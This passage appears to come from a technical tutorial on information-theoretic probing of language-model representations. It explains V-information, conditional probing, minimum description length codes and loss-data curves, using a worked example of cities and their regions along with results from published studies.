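The answer changes for a slightly different family, in which each predictor draws a straight line through the plane and can assign any probabilities to the two sides. The best line separates (1, −1) from the other three points. The features always differ on that point's side and differ in one case out of three on the other side, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty there. The V-information is 1 − 0.75 × 0.92 = 0.31 bits. Anyone reporting "linear V-information" therefore needs to describe the family fully, including how it turns scores into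 probabilities. With the usual softmax, a value of zero doesn't imply that every linear classifier performs at chance.

### Information about a single fact

V-information is an average over all cities. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, defined a version for one example, which they call pointwise V-information or PVI:

PVI(r → y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[r](y)

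Here g is the best predictor without the hidden state and g′ is the best one with it. In practice, the experimenter trains both and estimates V-information as the average PVI over held-out examples.

With four equally likely regions, the first term is 2 bits. If the probe gives Nairobi's true region a probability of 0.9, its PVI is 2 + log₂ 0.9 = 1.85 bits. If the probe gives another city's true region a probability of 0.05, the PVI is 2 + log₂ 0.05 = −2.32 bits, which means the probe would have done better on that city by ignoring the hidden state. PVI can be negative for a single city, but V-information, which is the average PVI, is never negative.

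PVI only partly determines whether a prediction is correct. With four equally likely regions, a PVI above 1 bit means the true region's probability exceeds 1/2, so the prediction must be right. A PVI below zero means the probability is under 1/4, so some other region must rank higher. Between 0 and 1 bit, the prediction can be right or wrong. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that predictions started to go wrong at around 0.5 bits in three text datasets, two with three classes and one with two.

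A very low PVI can also result from a wrong label. Ethayarajh and colleagues looked at the lowest-scoring examples in a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical and judged some of the labels to be wrong. For cities, a strongly negative PVI is a reason to check the label before concluding that the language model lacks the fact.

They also tested how stable the values are. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the values correlated above 0.80 between different models and above 0.85 between training runs of the same model. On the grammaticality dataset, which contained less usable information, the correlations between models were only 0.40 to 0.65. An attribute that the probe can barely decode will therefore give unreliable values for individual entities.

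An experimenter can also average PVI over a group, such as all African cities. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that this average isn't the group's own V-information, because the predictors were fitted to the whole dataset. If the experimenter retrained them on African cities only, every city would have the same region label and the V-information would be zero. The average still measures how hard African cities are for a probe trained on all regions.

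Comparing one city's PVI at two layers is riskier. Each layer has its own probe, trained to minimise the average loss over all cities rather than the loss for any one city. Ethayarajh and colleagues give a similar warning about comparing different versions of the same input. In one of their examples, PVI was higher after they shuffled the words of the sentences. If Nairobi's value falls from 1.85 to 1.6 bits between layers, training may have made the second layer's probe less confident about Nairobi because that lowered the average loss.

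### Conditional probing

Comparing a probe's loss with that of a baseline, such as a probe on the input embeddings, gives the difference

I_V(R → Y) − I_V(B → Y) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | R)

where B is the baseline representation. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, describe a case in which this is misleading. Suppose a hidden state encodes the part of speech only for words used in an unusual way, such as "house" as a verb. A word embedding can predict the common cases, which are far more numerous, so the difference is negative even though the hidden state contains something that the embedding lacks.

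Their solution is to give the baseline to both probes. One probe reads B joined to the hidden state, and the other reads B joined to a vector of zeros. The difference between their losses estimates the conditional V-information:

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

For an unlimited reader, this equals the simple difference whenever B is a function of R, as in Pimentel and colleagues' control functions. Such a reader can compute B from R, so being given B separately adds nothing. A linear probe may not be able to recover the embedding from a late layer, so the two formulas can differ.

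Hewitt and colleagues trained linear probes on five language tasks, using ELMo and RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with an embedding layer and twelve further layers. Their baseline was the embedding layer, which had a loss of 0.336 bits on parts of speech, 1.468 on dependency labels and 0.391 on named entities. The losses for three of the later layers, in bits, were:

| Layer | Part of speech, layer alone | With embedding | Dependency, layer alone | With embedding | Named entity, layer alone | With embedding |
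|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.117 | 0.109 | 0.627 | 0.593 | 0.167 | 0.164 |
| 8 | 0.129 | 0.108 | 0.633 | 0.598 | 0.168 | 0.171 |
| 12 | 0.161 | 0.116 | 0.746 | 0.682 | 0.191 | 0.185 |

A linear probe given only the hidden states extracts less information about parts of speech after the early layers. Its difference from the baseline falls from 0.219 bits at layer 4 to 0.175 at layer 12, while the value conditioned on the embedding falls only from 0.227 to 0.220. Most of the information that the probe can no longer extract at layer 12 is therefore also available from the embedding. For named entities, conditioning makes little difference to the trend.

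The ELMo results help show whether the first layer seemed better for tagging only because word identity is easier to read there, which Hewitt and Liang had left open. On coarse parts of speech, the first layer led the second by 0.04 bits by the simple difference and 0.02 bits after conditioning, so word identity explains some of the lead but not all.

In the table, adding the embedding at layer 8 raised the loss on named entities from 0.168 to 0.171 bits. The best linear probe can't do worse with the embedding, because it could ignore the extra input. The increase must come from training or the limited data, so differences of a few thousandths of a bit in these results mean little.

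### Conditioning on a city's name

For cities, the natural baseline is the input embeddings of the name's tokens. Names vary in length, so the experimenter might average the embeddings into one vector. Suppose a linear probe on this vector learns a few clues, such as "San", and has a loss of 1.5 bits. Adding layer B to the probe's input lowers the loss to 0.08 bits. The conditional V-information is then 1.42 bits, which is how much layer B adds for a linear reader who already has the average embedding.

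Conditional V-information only approximates the amount of stored knowledge. If a city's name is a single token, the language model learned that token's embedding in training, and the embedding may encode the city's region. Conditioning on it would then exclude some of the model's knowledge from the measure. The measure can also include more than stored knowledge, because an average embedding doesn't record the order of the tokens and a linear probe can't use combinations of them. If a later layer makes order or combinations linearly readable, conditional V-information can be higher even if the layer has retrieved no fact about the city. Using the same layer of an untrained network as the baseline would correct some of these errors.

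Spelling can predict more than one might expect. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, reanalysed linear probes that Gurnee and Tegmark had trained on Llama-2 models to predict the coordinates of places and the dates of people and works. Garg trained predictors on nothing but the short strings of letters in each name, and compared their R-squared with the published values:

| Attribute | Spelling only | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
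|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates, world places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Coordinates, New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Dates, historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

At world scale, the probes clearly do better than the spelling baseline. For New York City, the smaller model's probe did worse than the baseline, and the larger model's score was within the baseline's 95% confidence interval. These comparisons subtract the baseline rather than condition on it, so they can't rule out that the hidden states contain information about New York that the names lack.

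Garg also shows that conditional results from different datasets may not be comparable. In one experiment, small transformers combined the results of simulated studies. When the data became noisier, the conditional gain in R-squared for one quantity fell from 0.58 to 0.31. But the most that any representation could have added, estimated with linear predictors, also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the hidden states provided about 95% of the available gain in both cases.

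For cities with unambiguous names, a layer can add at most the baseline's entire loss, which is 1.5 bits. Layer B adds 1.42 bits, or 95% of that. In another set of cities, where spelling leaves only 0.7 bits of uncertainty, no layer could add more than that, so a lower conditional value there wouldn't mean that the model knew less about those cities.

### The choice of family

The experimenter must choose V before V-information can be computed, and the choice can reverse a conclusion. Xu and colleagues showed this with features designed to hide sensitive attributes such as race or gender. They trained the features to have little V-information about these attributes for one family of neural networks, then tried to recover the attributes with other families. On three datasets, the other families usually extracted more information than the original family. An estimate near zero for one family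 is therefore weak evidence that the attribute is absent from the features.

Hewitt and colleagues treat V as a hypothesis about how a representation encodes a property, without claiming that any family is correct, and recommend choosing it for reasons outside the theory. On this view, 1.9 bits of linear V-information is strong evidence that a linear probe can read regions at layer B. If linear probes get 0.3 bits and MLP probes get 1.9, the linear-encoding hypothesis fails, though the MLP may have computed the region itself.

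Linear V-information has the same problem with country and currency as mutual information. If the hidden states clearly separate the 20 countries but contain nothing else about currency, linear V-information can still be the full 2 bits. This is because it is defined using the best probe in the family, whose weights contain the correct currency for each country.

### Estimates from limited data

The probe that an experimenter trains is rarely the best one in its family. Limited training data raises its expected loss on new cities above the conditional V-entropy, so the estimate of V-information tends to be too low. If the probe on layer A needs more than 512 training cities to reach its best result, for example, the true values for layers A and B might be 1.98 and 1.95 bits, and layer A would have more V-information despite its lower estimate.

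The shortfall can also come from the training procedure. A linear probe's training loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which uses language models themselves as the predictive family, notes that this guarantee does not hold for families that large. An MLP probe can therefore give a lower estimate than a linear probe, even though its true V-information must be at least as high.

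Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest training on increasing fractions of the data to check whether the estimate levels off. On SNLI, 80% of the training data gave the same estimate as all of it. They also found that overfitting affects V-information before it affects accuracy, because models become less certain about correct answers well before they begin to choose wrong ones. After ten passes through the data, the estimates for four models were at their lowest, though test accuracy had dropped only slightly. Development loss is therefore a better guide than accuracy for deciding when to stop training.

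Xu and colleagues proved a bound on the estimation error. It applies when the experimenter fits the predictors and measures their loss on the same n examples. If every log-probability lies between −B and B, where B is now a number, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ

|true value − estimate| ≤ 4C + 2B √(2 log(1/δ) / n)

The term C is the family's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well its members can fit random noise on n examples. The second term depends on the family only through B.

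For a dataset like the cities, the bound can be empty. Let B be 10 nats, which allows probabilities as low as 0.000045, and let n be 1,024 and δ be 0.05. The second term is

2 × 10 × √(2 × 3.00 / 1,024) = 1.53 nats

The entropy of the region is log 4 = 1.39 nats, so the V-information must lie between 0 and 1.39, and a margin of 1.53 excludes no value in that range, even before adding 4C. Reducing the second term to 0.1 nats would take about 240,000 examples. Forbidding probabilities below 1% would reduce B to 4.6 and the term to 0.70 nats, but it would change the predictive family and still leave a margin of half the entropy.

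The complexity term is a more serious problem. Cover's theorem implies that a linear probe can usually fit any labels in a dataset this small, and increasing its weights then brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. An estimate from the training data would therefore be 2 bits even if the region labels were shuffled.

Held-out data avoids this problem. If the losses on individual test cities at layer A have a standard deviation of 0.6 bits, the average over 256 cities has a standard error of about 0.04 bits. This standard error applies only to the loss of the probe that the experimenter trained. A better linear probe could exist, so the result supports a lower bound on V-information but not an upper one.

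Cover's theorem also affects the definition itself. If the 1,024 cities are the whole population rather than a sample, the best linear probe fits all of them. Linear V-information is then exactly 2 bits for a trained network, an untrained one and a table of random vectors, just like mutual information. This is always a risk for attributes of countries, because there are only about 200 countries. Limiting the size of the weights would shrink the family of probes and could restore the differences between the three cases, but the result would depend on the limit.

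Held-out estimates can still separate a trained network from a table of random vectors, because the probe must learn from 512 cities and predict the rest. The difference here comes entirely from how well the probe generalises from limited data. Hewitt and colleagues explicitly set generalisation aside, because they treat training only as a way to approximate the best member of the family. For a small set of entities, layers may differ mainly in how many examples a probe needs.

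## Minimum description length: the cost of learning to read the attribute

V-information describes the best probe in a family, regardless of how many examples are needed to find it. Minimum description length (MDL) also accounts for how hard that probe is to find. It is the number of bits needed to send all the labels to someone who has the hidden states but neither the labels nor a trained probe. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, introduced it as an alternative to probe accuracy. They computed it in two ways taken from Blier and Ollivier (2018), *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, which measured how well neural networks compress image labels.

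### Sending regions to someone who has the hidden states

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the hidden states of the 1,024 cities in the same order, but only the sender knows the cities' regions. The sender wants to transmit the exact list of regions in as few bits as possible. The uniform code gives each region a two-bit code word, so the list takes 2,048 bits. This code doesn't use the hidden states.

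If both people already had the same trained probe, the sender could use shorter code words for the regions that the probe considers likely. Say that for one city the probe gives the four regions probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The code words 0, 10, 110 and 111 suit these probabilities. None of them is the beginning of another, so the receiver can tell where each one ends. Their lengths are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, which is −log₂ q in each case. For most probabilities −log₂ q isn't a whole number, but a code that treats the whole list as one message comes within a single bit of the total. Ignoring that bit, the codelength is

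L = −Σ log₂ q(yᵢ | hᵢ) = n × CE

where CE is the probe's cross-entropy. A loss of 0.2 bits therefore means that the sender needs 0.2 bits per city.

But the receiver doesn't have the trained probe, and a measure that ignored the bits needed to send it would be useless. By Cover's theorem, the sender could train a linear probe on the full list and reach a loss near zero even if the regions were shuffled. The weights would then contain the labels. However, sending the weights in the usual 32-bit format takes far too many bits. A linear probe for four regions has 16,388 weights, which take 524,416 bits, or 256 times as many as the labels take without a probe.

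When the code length includes the bits needed to describe the probe, a short code is strong evidence of a real pattern. Blier and Ollivier show this by counting. There are few short messages, so only a tiny share of possible label lists can have short codes. If someone drew the 1,024 regions at random, the chance that a given code would need fewer than 2,037 bits is below 1 in 1,000. This bound holds for any type of probe, whereas a perfect fit to the training labels is not evidence of a pattern.

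### The variational code

The most direct approach is to send the weights first and then the labels. To send the weights in fewer bits, the sender and receiver agree on a prior α, a probability distribution over weights, and round each weight to a precision ε. A list θ of m rounded weights then has a probability of about α(θ) × εᵐ and takes −log₂(α(θ)εᵐ) bits to send. Coarser rounding reduces the number of bits needed for the weights but makes the predictions worse, and some weights need more precision than others.

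The variational code solves this by training a distribution over the weights, β, instead of a single list. The distribution is narrow for weights that have to be accurate and wide for those that hardly matter. The transmission works as follows:

1. The sender draws weights θ from β. To make the random choices, she uses bits from some other message that she also wants to send. This uses up −log₂(β(θ)εᵐ) of those bits.
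2. She sends θ, which costs −log₂(α(θ)εᵐ) bits, and then the labels, using the probe with weights θ.
3. The receiver now has the labels, so he can repeat her training and obtain β. From β and θ he works out which bits she used for the draw, and so receives that part of the other message for free.

Subtracting the free bits leaves a weight cost of log₂(β(θ)/α(θ)), which no longer depends on the precision. Averaged over draws, this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between β and α, so the total is

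L_var = KL(β ‖ α) + E_β[−Σ log₂ q_θ(yᵢ | hᵢ)]

Training minimises this sum. Nobody actually transmits anything, since only the length matters.

If each weight has a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a weight that the data don't constrain adds nothing to the code length, because β can equal the prior. A weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 adds 3.3 bits. For the code to be shorter than 2,048 bits, the 16,388 weights of the linear probe must add less than an eighth of a bit each on average, even if the predictions are perfect, so most of them have to stay close to the prior. Voita and Titov used a prior that favours weights near zero, and their training method removes whole units that the probe doesn't need.

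### The online code

The online code, also called the prequential code, never sends the weights. The sender and receiver agree on the type of probe, the training procedure, its random seed and a division of the cities into blocks. Then:

1. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels with the uniform code, at log₂ K bits each.
2. Both people train the same probe on those labels.
3. The sender uses that probe to encode the next block.
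4. Both train a new probe on all the labels sent so far, and they repeat the process until the list is complete.

The codelength is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σₛ Σ log₂ qₛ(yᵢ | hᵢ)

where qₛ is the probe trained on blocks 1 to s, and the inner sum runs over the labels in block s + 1. The price of learning appears in the early blocks, where probes trained on few cities predict badly.

The online code encodes each label with a probe that has not been trained on it, so every loss in the sum is a held-out loss. If each city has only one hidden state, this makes the online code entity-disjoint. If the dataset has several sentences about each city, the experimenter has to keep them in the same block, or later probes can use memorised labels.

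Retraining after every label would mean training a new model for each example, as *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) notes, so in practice one retrains after each block of labels instead. Voita and Titov's blocks ended at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 50% and 100% of the data, roughly doubling each time.

The online code is easier to use because it needs only an ordinary probe, trained several times. The variational code requires a different loss function and a probe with distributions in place of weights. It is better for seeing how large a probe the attribute needs, because it shows which units remain after training.

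### Two layers compared

The probes on the city data had final losses of 0.2 bits at layer A and 0.1 bits at layer B. The online code also uses the losses of probes trained on fewer cities:

| Cities encoded | Cities in training | Loss at A | Bits at A | Loss at B | Bits at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 0 | 2.0 | 128.0 | 2.0 | 128.0 |
| 65–128 | 64 | 0.8 | 51.2 | 1.6 | 102.4 |
| 129–256 | 128 | 0.5 | 64.0 | 1.2 | 153.6 |
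| 257–512 | 256 | 0.3 | 76.8 | 0.6 | 153.6 |
| 513–1,024 | 512 | 0.2 | 102.4 | 0.1 | 51.2 |
| Total | | | 422.4 | | 588.8 |

Researchers often report compression, the uniform codelength divided by the actual codelength. This ratio is 2,048/422.4 = 4.85 for layer A and 3.48 for layer B.

The codelength is 166.4 bits shorter at layer A, although layer B has the lower final loss and the higher estimate of V-information. After 64 cities, the probe on layer A has removed 1.2 of the 2 bits of uncertainty about a new city's region, compared with 0.4 at layer B. The probe learns to read the region more easily from layer A, at least with a dataset of this size, but such rankings can reverse with more data.

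If the network keeps city names distinct, a reader who already knew how regions depend on hidden states would need no bits to recover the regions, so all 422.4 bits go to learning that dependence. Codelength also distinguishes layer A from a table of random vectors, which has the same mutual information with the region. A probe could learn nothing from the random table about new cities, so the code would take about 2,048 bits or more.

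Voita and Titov also split the online codelength into a label part, which is the final probe's loss on all the data, and a probe part, which is the rest. If the final losses stayed at 0.2 and 0.1 bits, the probe part would be 217.6 bits at layer A and 486.4 at layer B. But a linear probe trained on all 1,024 cities can bring its loss on them close to zero, and then almost all of the codelength would count as the probe part. For small datasets it makes more sense to calculate the label part from the held-out loss at which the probe levels off.

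For some years, the idea that this remainder measures the probe's complexity was only a heuristic. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves a version of it by showing that the remainder is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights. That length is relative to the weights the training algorithm tends to produce on the given inputs, so it depends on the algorithm as well as the hidden states.

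### Voita and Titov's experiments

The 2020 experiments used ELMo, the same recurrent model that Hewitt and Liang had probed, and repeated their control task of giving each word a random tag. The probe was an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 holds ELMo's word embeddings, which don't depend on the sentence. Each cell in the table gives the result for real tags and then for random ones:

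| Layer | Accuracy | Variational code, kilobits | Online code, kilobits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. This can happen because a random tag depends only on the word, while the real tag of a word such as "house" also depends on the sentence. But the code for the random tags was much longer, because the probe needs many examples, or many precise weights, to learn thousands of arbitrary word-tag pairs. Of the ten probe sizes Voita and Titov tried at this layer, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave a longer code for them.

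The variational code also removed units from the probe. At layer 1, the two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for random tags. Training therefore set the probe's size, whereas Hewitt and Liang had compared several sizes by hand to find a selective one.

In a second set of experiments, Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a version that kept the trained embeddings but had random weights above them. They concluded that codelength separates the two models better than accuracy does. On part-of-speech tagging at layer 1, for example, accuracy was 97.8% for the trained model and 95.7% for the untrained one, while the online codelengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

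Part of that contrast comes from the choice of scale. Expressed as error rates, the same accuracies are 2.2% and 4.3%, which is a larger ratio than that of the codelengths. The results at layer 1 for all seven tasks were:

| Task | Errors, trained / untrained | Ratio | Online code, kilobits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 2.2% / 4.3% | 1.95 | 192 / 294 | 1.53 |
| Phrase type | 13.6% / 22.4% | 1.65 | 570 / 1,081 | 1.90 |
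| Dependency label | 6.0% / 9.7% | 1.62 | 74 / 106 | 1.43 |
| Named entity | 5.0% / 6.5% | 1.30 | 27 / 35 | 1.30 |
| Semantic role | 8.1% / 15.6% | 1.93 | 212 / 365 | 1.72 |
| Coreference | 7.1% / 9.3% | 1.31 | 51 / 65 | 1.27 |
| Relation | 24.8% / 30.9% | 1.25 | 8.8 / 11.8 | 1.34 |

Codelength's ratio is clearly larger on only two tasks. The control-task results are better evidence for the method, because accuracy supported the wrong conclusion there and codelength did not.

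### Whether the method needs tuning

Voita and Titov claim that MDL probing makes a search for probe settings unnecessary. Their results for real part-of-speech tags support this. Across the ten probe sizes, the online code took 87 to 96 kilobits at layer 1 and 107 to 116 at layer 2, so the order of the layers never changed. It also stayed the same across five random seeds, while the order by accuracy did not. The codelengths for random tags varied more, from 696 to 1,016 kilobits at layer 2, so the gap between real and random labels depends heavily on the size of the probe. All ten probes were similar MLPs, trained on about 950,000 labelled words. Several other choices matter more when there are only a thousand cities.

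The codelength depends on the prior, a choice that has nothing to do with the hidden states. A weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 takes 3.3 bits to encode under a prior with standard deviation 1. It takes 72 bits if the prior's standard deviation is 0.1, and 5.9 bits if it is 10. Training under a different prior would produce different weights, which would partly offset these differences but not remove them.

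Blier and Ollivier chose their prior's standard deviation, 0.05, to make the variational code as short as possible. The code still took 89.0 kilobits for the labels of 50,000 small photographs, compared with 45.3 for the online code and 166 for the uniform one. Since other priors gave similar results, they doubted that the prior was the main cause of its length. The variational codelength is only an upper bound on the ideal Bayesian codelength, and the bound is loose if β poorly approximates the true distribution of plausible weights.

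Voita and Titov's two codes agreed much better, and the paper suggests this may be due to its different variational method. But on coreference at layer 2, the variational code was longer for the trained model than for the untrained one (56.8 against 54.3 kilobits), while the online code was shorter (55 against 65). For named entities and relations, layer 1 had a shorter variational code than layer 2 but a longer online code. The relation dataset was the smallest, with 6,851 training examples, and at layer 0 its online code was 38% longer than its variational code.

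In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) argue for more tuning. They use the Bayesian evidence, the probability of the labels averaged over the weights the prior allows. Its negative logarithm is the codelength that the variational code approximates. For each representation, they select the number of hidden layers and the strength of weight decay that give the highest evidence. Weight decay corresponds to a normal prior, so choosing its strength also sets the prior. The best probe varied between tasks and representations, and even linear probes overfitted when the weight decay was too weak. Comparing two layers with one fixed probe can therefore favour the layer that the probe happens to suit.

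Description length can account for such a search. The sender can try 1,000 settings and tell the receiver which one she chose, which adds about 10 bits. This is small compared with the 166.4-bit difference between layers A and B. It is more accurate to say that tuning adds little to the description length in MDL probing than to say that it is unnecessary.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that the online code depends on the learning algorithm and has no separate penalty for a complex model. According to *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024), a complete description would also have to include the algorithm itself. For a linear probe with a standard training procedure, this would add few bits, and the same number for both layers. But if the sender and receiver agreed on a probe that recovers the city's name from the hidden state and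 looks it up in an atlas, the code would take almost no bits for any network that keeps names distinct, even an untrained one. The same concern applies, to a lesser degree, to any probe with pretrained parts.

For the online code, the experimenter also has to choose the blocks. If the first block contained 512 cities instead of 64, the totals would be

Layer A: 512 × 2 + 512 × 0.2 = 1,126.4 bits

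Layer B: 512 × 2 + 512 × 0.1 = 1,075.2 bits

and layer B would win. The original blocks give shorter codes for both layers and are therefore the better choice, but a paper that reports only the compression leaves readers unable to check this.

The order of the cities also matters. If the list is sorted by region, the first 256 cities could all be African, and a probe trained on them would give the other regions almost no probability. Random orders avoid this but still produce different totals. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, warn that the variance can be large on small datasets and recommend averaging. The experimenter can repeat the calculation with many random orders, using the same ones for both layers, and report the spread.

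Poor early predictions also affect small datasets the most. A large probe trained on a few dozen cities may assign high probability to wrong labels and do worse than the uniform code. In one of Blier and Ollivier's image experiments, a large network predicted new labels better than the uniform code after 1,000 images, but its total codelength fell below the uniform total only after 5,000. Probes are much smaller than that network, but a dataset of 1,024 cities leaves little data to make up for bad early blocks. Blier and Ollivier shortened their codes by switching between models as the data grew. A simple version for cities would let the sender use the uniform code for any block where it is shorter, and send one extra bit per block to announce her choice.

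### Later uses

Researchers have since applied the online code to several kinds of model, often alongside other measures. In *SocioProbe*, Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) probed for the gender and age of a text's author. Codelength showed the same trends as the usual measure, an accuracy-like score called F₁.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, used a dataset of 396,347 biographies to measure how well a probe could compress a person's gender from each layer of BERT, RoBERTa and a newer text-embedding model. As a baseline, they used the same models with random weights. Compression was highest in the final layer of every model. At some layer close to the end, however, the untrained version compressed gender better than the trained one. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar interpret this as the models suppressing gender and later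 restoring it. (Their formula divides the online codelength by the uniform one, which would make lower values better, but their discussion treats higher values as more compression.)

A simpler possible explanation is that an untrained network passes on words such as "she" from a biography in a form that a probe can easily use, while a trained layer mixes them with other information. A short code shows that the attribute is easy to learn from the hidden states, but not that the model learned it in training. Immer and colleagues never found that random representations did better than trained ones, but their random baselines were easier to beat. Their random vectors either had no connection with the text or identified only the word, whereas an untrained network responds to every word in its input.

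The method has also been applied beyond ordinary text models. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses compression to compare how well models trained on word forms encode the features of speech sounds. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies the online code to Chronos, a model of numerical time series, and includes a control task that a good probe should fail to compress. To save computation, the study keeps updating one probe on a mixture of new and old examples instead of training a new one for each block. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) instead use description length to test explanations of language models' behaviour. None of these studies measures knowledge of facts about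 entities.

### The price of a map from country to currency

For facts, codelength has an advantage over accuracy, mutual information and V-information because it includes the information the probe has to learn. In the earlier example, 320 cities are in 20 countries that share four currencies. If the hidden states contain only the country, the best probe's weights have to map country to currency. That map adds to the codelength but doesn't reduce V-information.

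Suppose an ideal reader recognises immediately which cities belong to the same group, and the sender transmits one label at a time. The first label in each group costs 2 bits and the rest cost nothing. The uniform code takes 640 bits, and the ideal codelengths are:

| Hidden states contain | Real currency | Currency shuffled by country |
|---|---|---|
| The country only | 40 bits | 40 bits |
| The currency only | 8 bits | 500 bits or more |
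| Both | As few as 8 bits | 40 bits |

Codelength can distinguish a model that encodes only the country from one that also encodes the currency, which accuracy on new cities couldn't do. If the real currencies have a shorter code than the shuffled ones, the hidden states contain information that groups countries by currency, though that information could still be location.

The 32-bit difference is small and easy to miss. A first block of 64 random cities would already include nearly all 20 countries. The sender would need 128 bits to encode it whatever the hidden states contained, and the probe would have been trained on almost the whole map before the second block. To detect the difference, the experimenter should put only a few cities in each of the first blocks and average over many orders and many shuffles.

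## Curves over training data and probe capacity

In the comparison of two layers, the hidden states of layer A gave the shorter code for the regions of 1,024 cities, while those of layer B gave the lower final loss. Both results come from the same probes, trained on increasing numbers of cities. Whitney and colleagues suggest plotting loss against the amount of training data, which they call a loss-data curve, and looking at the whole curve before reducing it to one number.

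### The loss-data curve

The horizontal axis is the number of training examples, n. The vertical axis is L(n), the expected held-out loss of a probe trained on n examples, averaged over random choices of those examples. For the two layers it passes through these points:

| Training cities | 0 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at A, bits | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Loss at B, bits | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

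The curves cross somewhere between 256 and 512 cities.

Most of the earlier measures can be read from this curve. The usual probing result is its height at one value of n, and the online codelength is the area under it from zero to n. If the probe is unrestricted and n grows without limit, the height approaches H(Y | R), and subtracting that from the entropy of the labels gives the mutual information. For a fixed probe family, the same calculation gives V-information, provided training finds the best probe in the family.

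Curves for factual knowledge cannot always reach these limits. An experimenter can collect more than 1,024 cities, but there are only about 200 countries, so the curve for an attribute of countries has to stop at about 200 examples.

### When more data reverse the ranking

Whitney and colleagues give an extreme example of two representations whose ranking depends on the training set size n. Each input is a string of d random bits. The label is 1 if a fixed but unknown subset of the positions contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. With two positions in the subset, this is XOR. One representation is a noisy copy of the label, wrong with probability α. The other is the string itself.

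The noisy copy gives an accuracy of 1 − α without any training, and no amount of data improves it. With the string, a learner given the form of the rule can find the positions by solving linear equations modulo 2, one for each training example. It needs d linearly independent strings, after which it makes no mistakes.

Suppose d is 20 and α is 0.1. The noisy copy then has a loss of 0.47 bits at every n. The expected loss from the string falls below that at 20 training examples, and with 30 the chance that the learner still lacks 20 independent strings is under 1 in 1,000. The string needs more examples before its codelength is also shorter. Its total codelength is at most 20 bits, because each independent example adds 1 bit and the learner can work out all the others. The noisy copy adds 0.47 bits per example, so its total first exceeds 20 bits at the 43rd. With 30 examples, the noisy copy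 therefore still has the shorter codelength, although the string already allows much better predictions.

The crossing point also depends on the learner. A linear probe can't compute the parity of two or more bits, so its loss on the string would stay at 1 bit however many examples it saw. An MLP can compute parity, but ordinary gradient training may need far more than 20 examples to learn it.

The same delay affects the two layers. If their losses stayed at 0.2 and 0.1 bits beyond 512 training cities, layer B's 166.4-bit deficit would shrink by 0.1 bits with each new city. The codelengths would become equal at 1,024 + 1,664 = 2,688 cities, long after the losses had crossed.

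### The cost of reaching a chosen loss

Whitney and colleagues object that loss and codelength at a fixed n describe a particular dataset, and that both will rank representations even when no probe has yet learned the task. They propose choosing a tolerance ε, a loss low enough to count as success, and measuring what it takes to get there. The ε sample complexity is the smallest sufficient number of examples:

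εSC = min { n : L(n) ≤ ε }

The surplus description length is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at ε:

SDL = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε), summed over i = 1, 2, 3, …

This is the extra codelength from having to learn a predictor instead of starting with one whose loss is ε. Once the curve falls below ε, more data add nothing to either measure, assuming the loss never rises again.

With a tolerance of 0.3 bits, and with each block of cities charged at the loss of the probe trained before it, the surpluses are

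Layer A: 64 × 1.7 + 64 × 0.5 + 128 × 0.2 = 166.4 bits

Layer B: 64 × 1.7 + 64 × 1.3 + 128 × 0.9 + 256 × 0.3 = 384 bits

(That layer A's surplus equals the difference between the two codelengths is a coincidence.) A stricter tolerance changes the result:

| Tolerance | Layer | Cities needed | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 bits | A | 256 | 166.4 bits |
| 0.3 bits | B | 512 | 384 bits |
| 0.15 bits | A | Not reached | More than 268.8 bits |
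| 0.15 bits | B | 512 | 460.8 bits |

If layer A's loss stays at 0.2 bits, it never qualifies at 0.15, and its surplus grows by 0.05 bits with every further city.

These numbers are approximate. Layer A reaches 0.3 bits somewhere between 128 and 256 cities, and 256 is only the first tested size past that point. The surpluses are overestimates because the loss falls within each block. Calculating each block's surplus from the loss of the probe trained after it gives lower limits of 44.8 bits for layer A and 179.2 bits for layer B. Layer A's upper limit is below layer B's lower limit, so layer A has the smaller surplus at this tolerance regardless of the curves' shape between the measured points.

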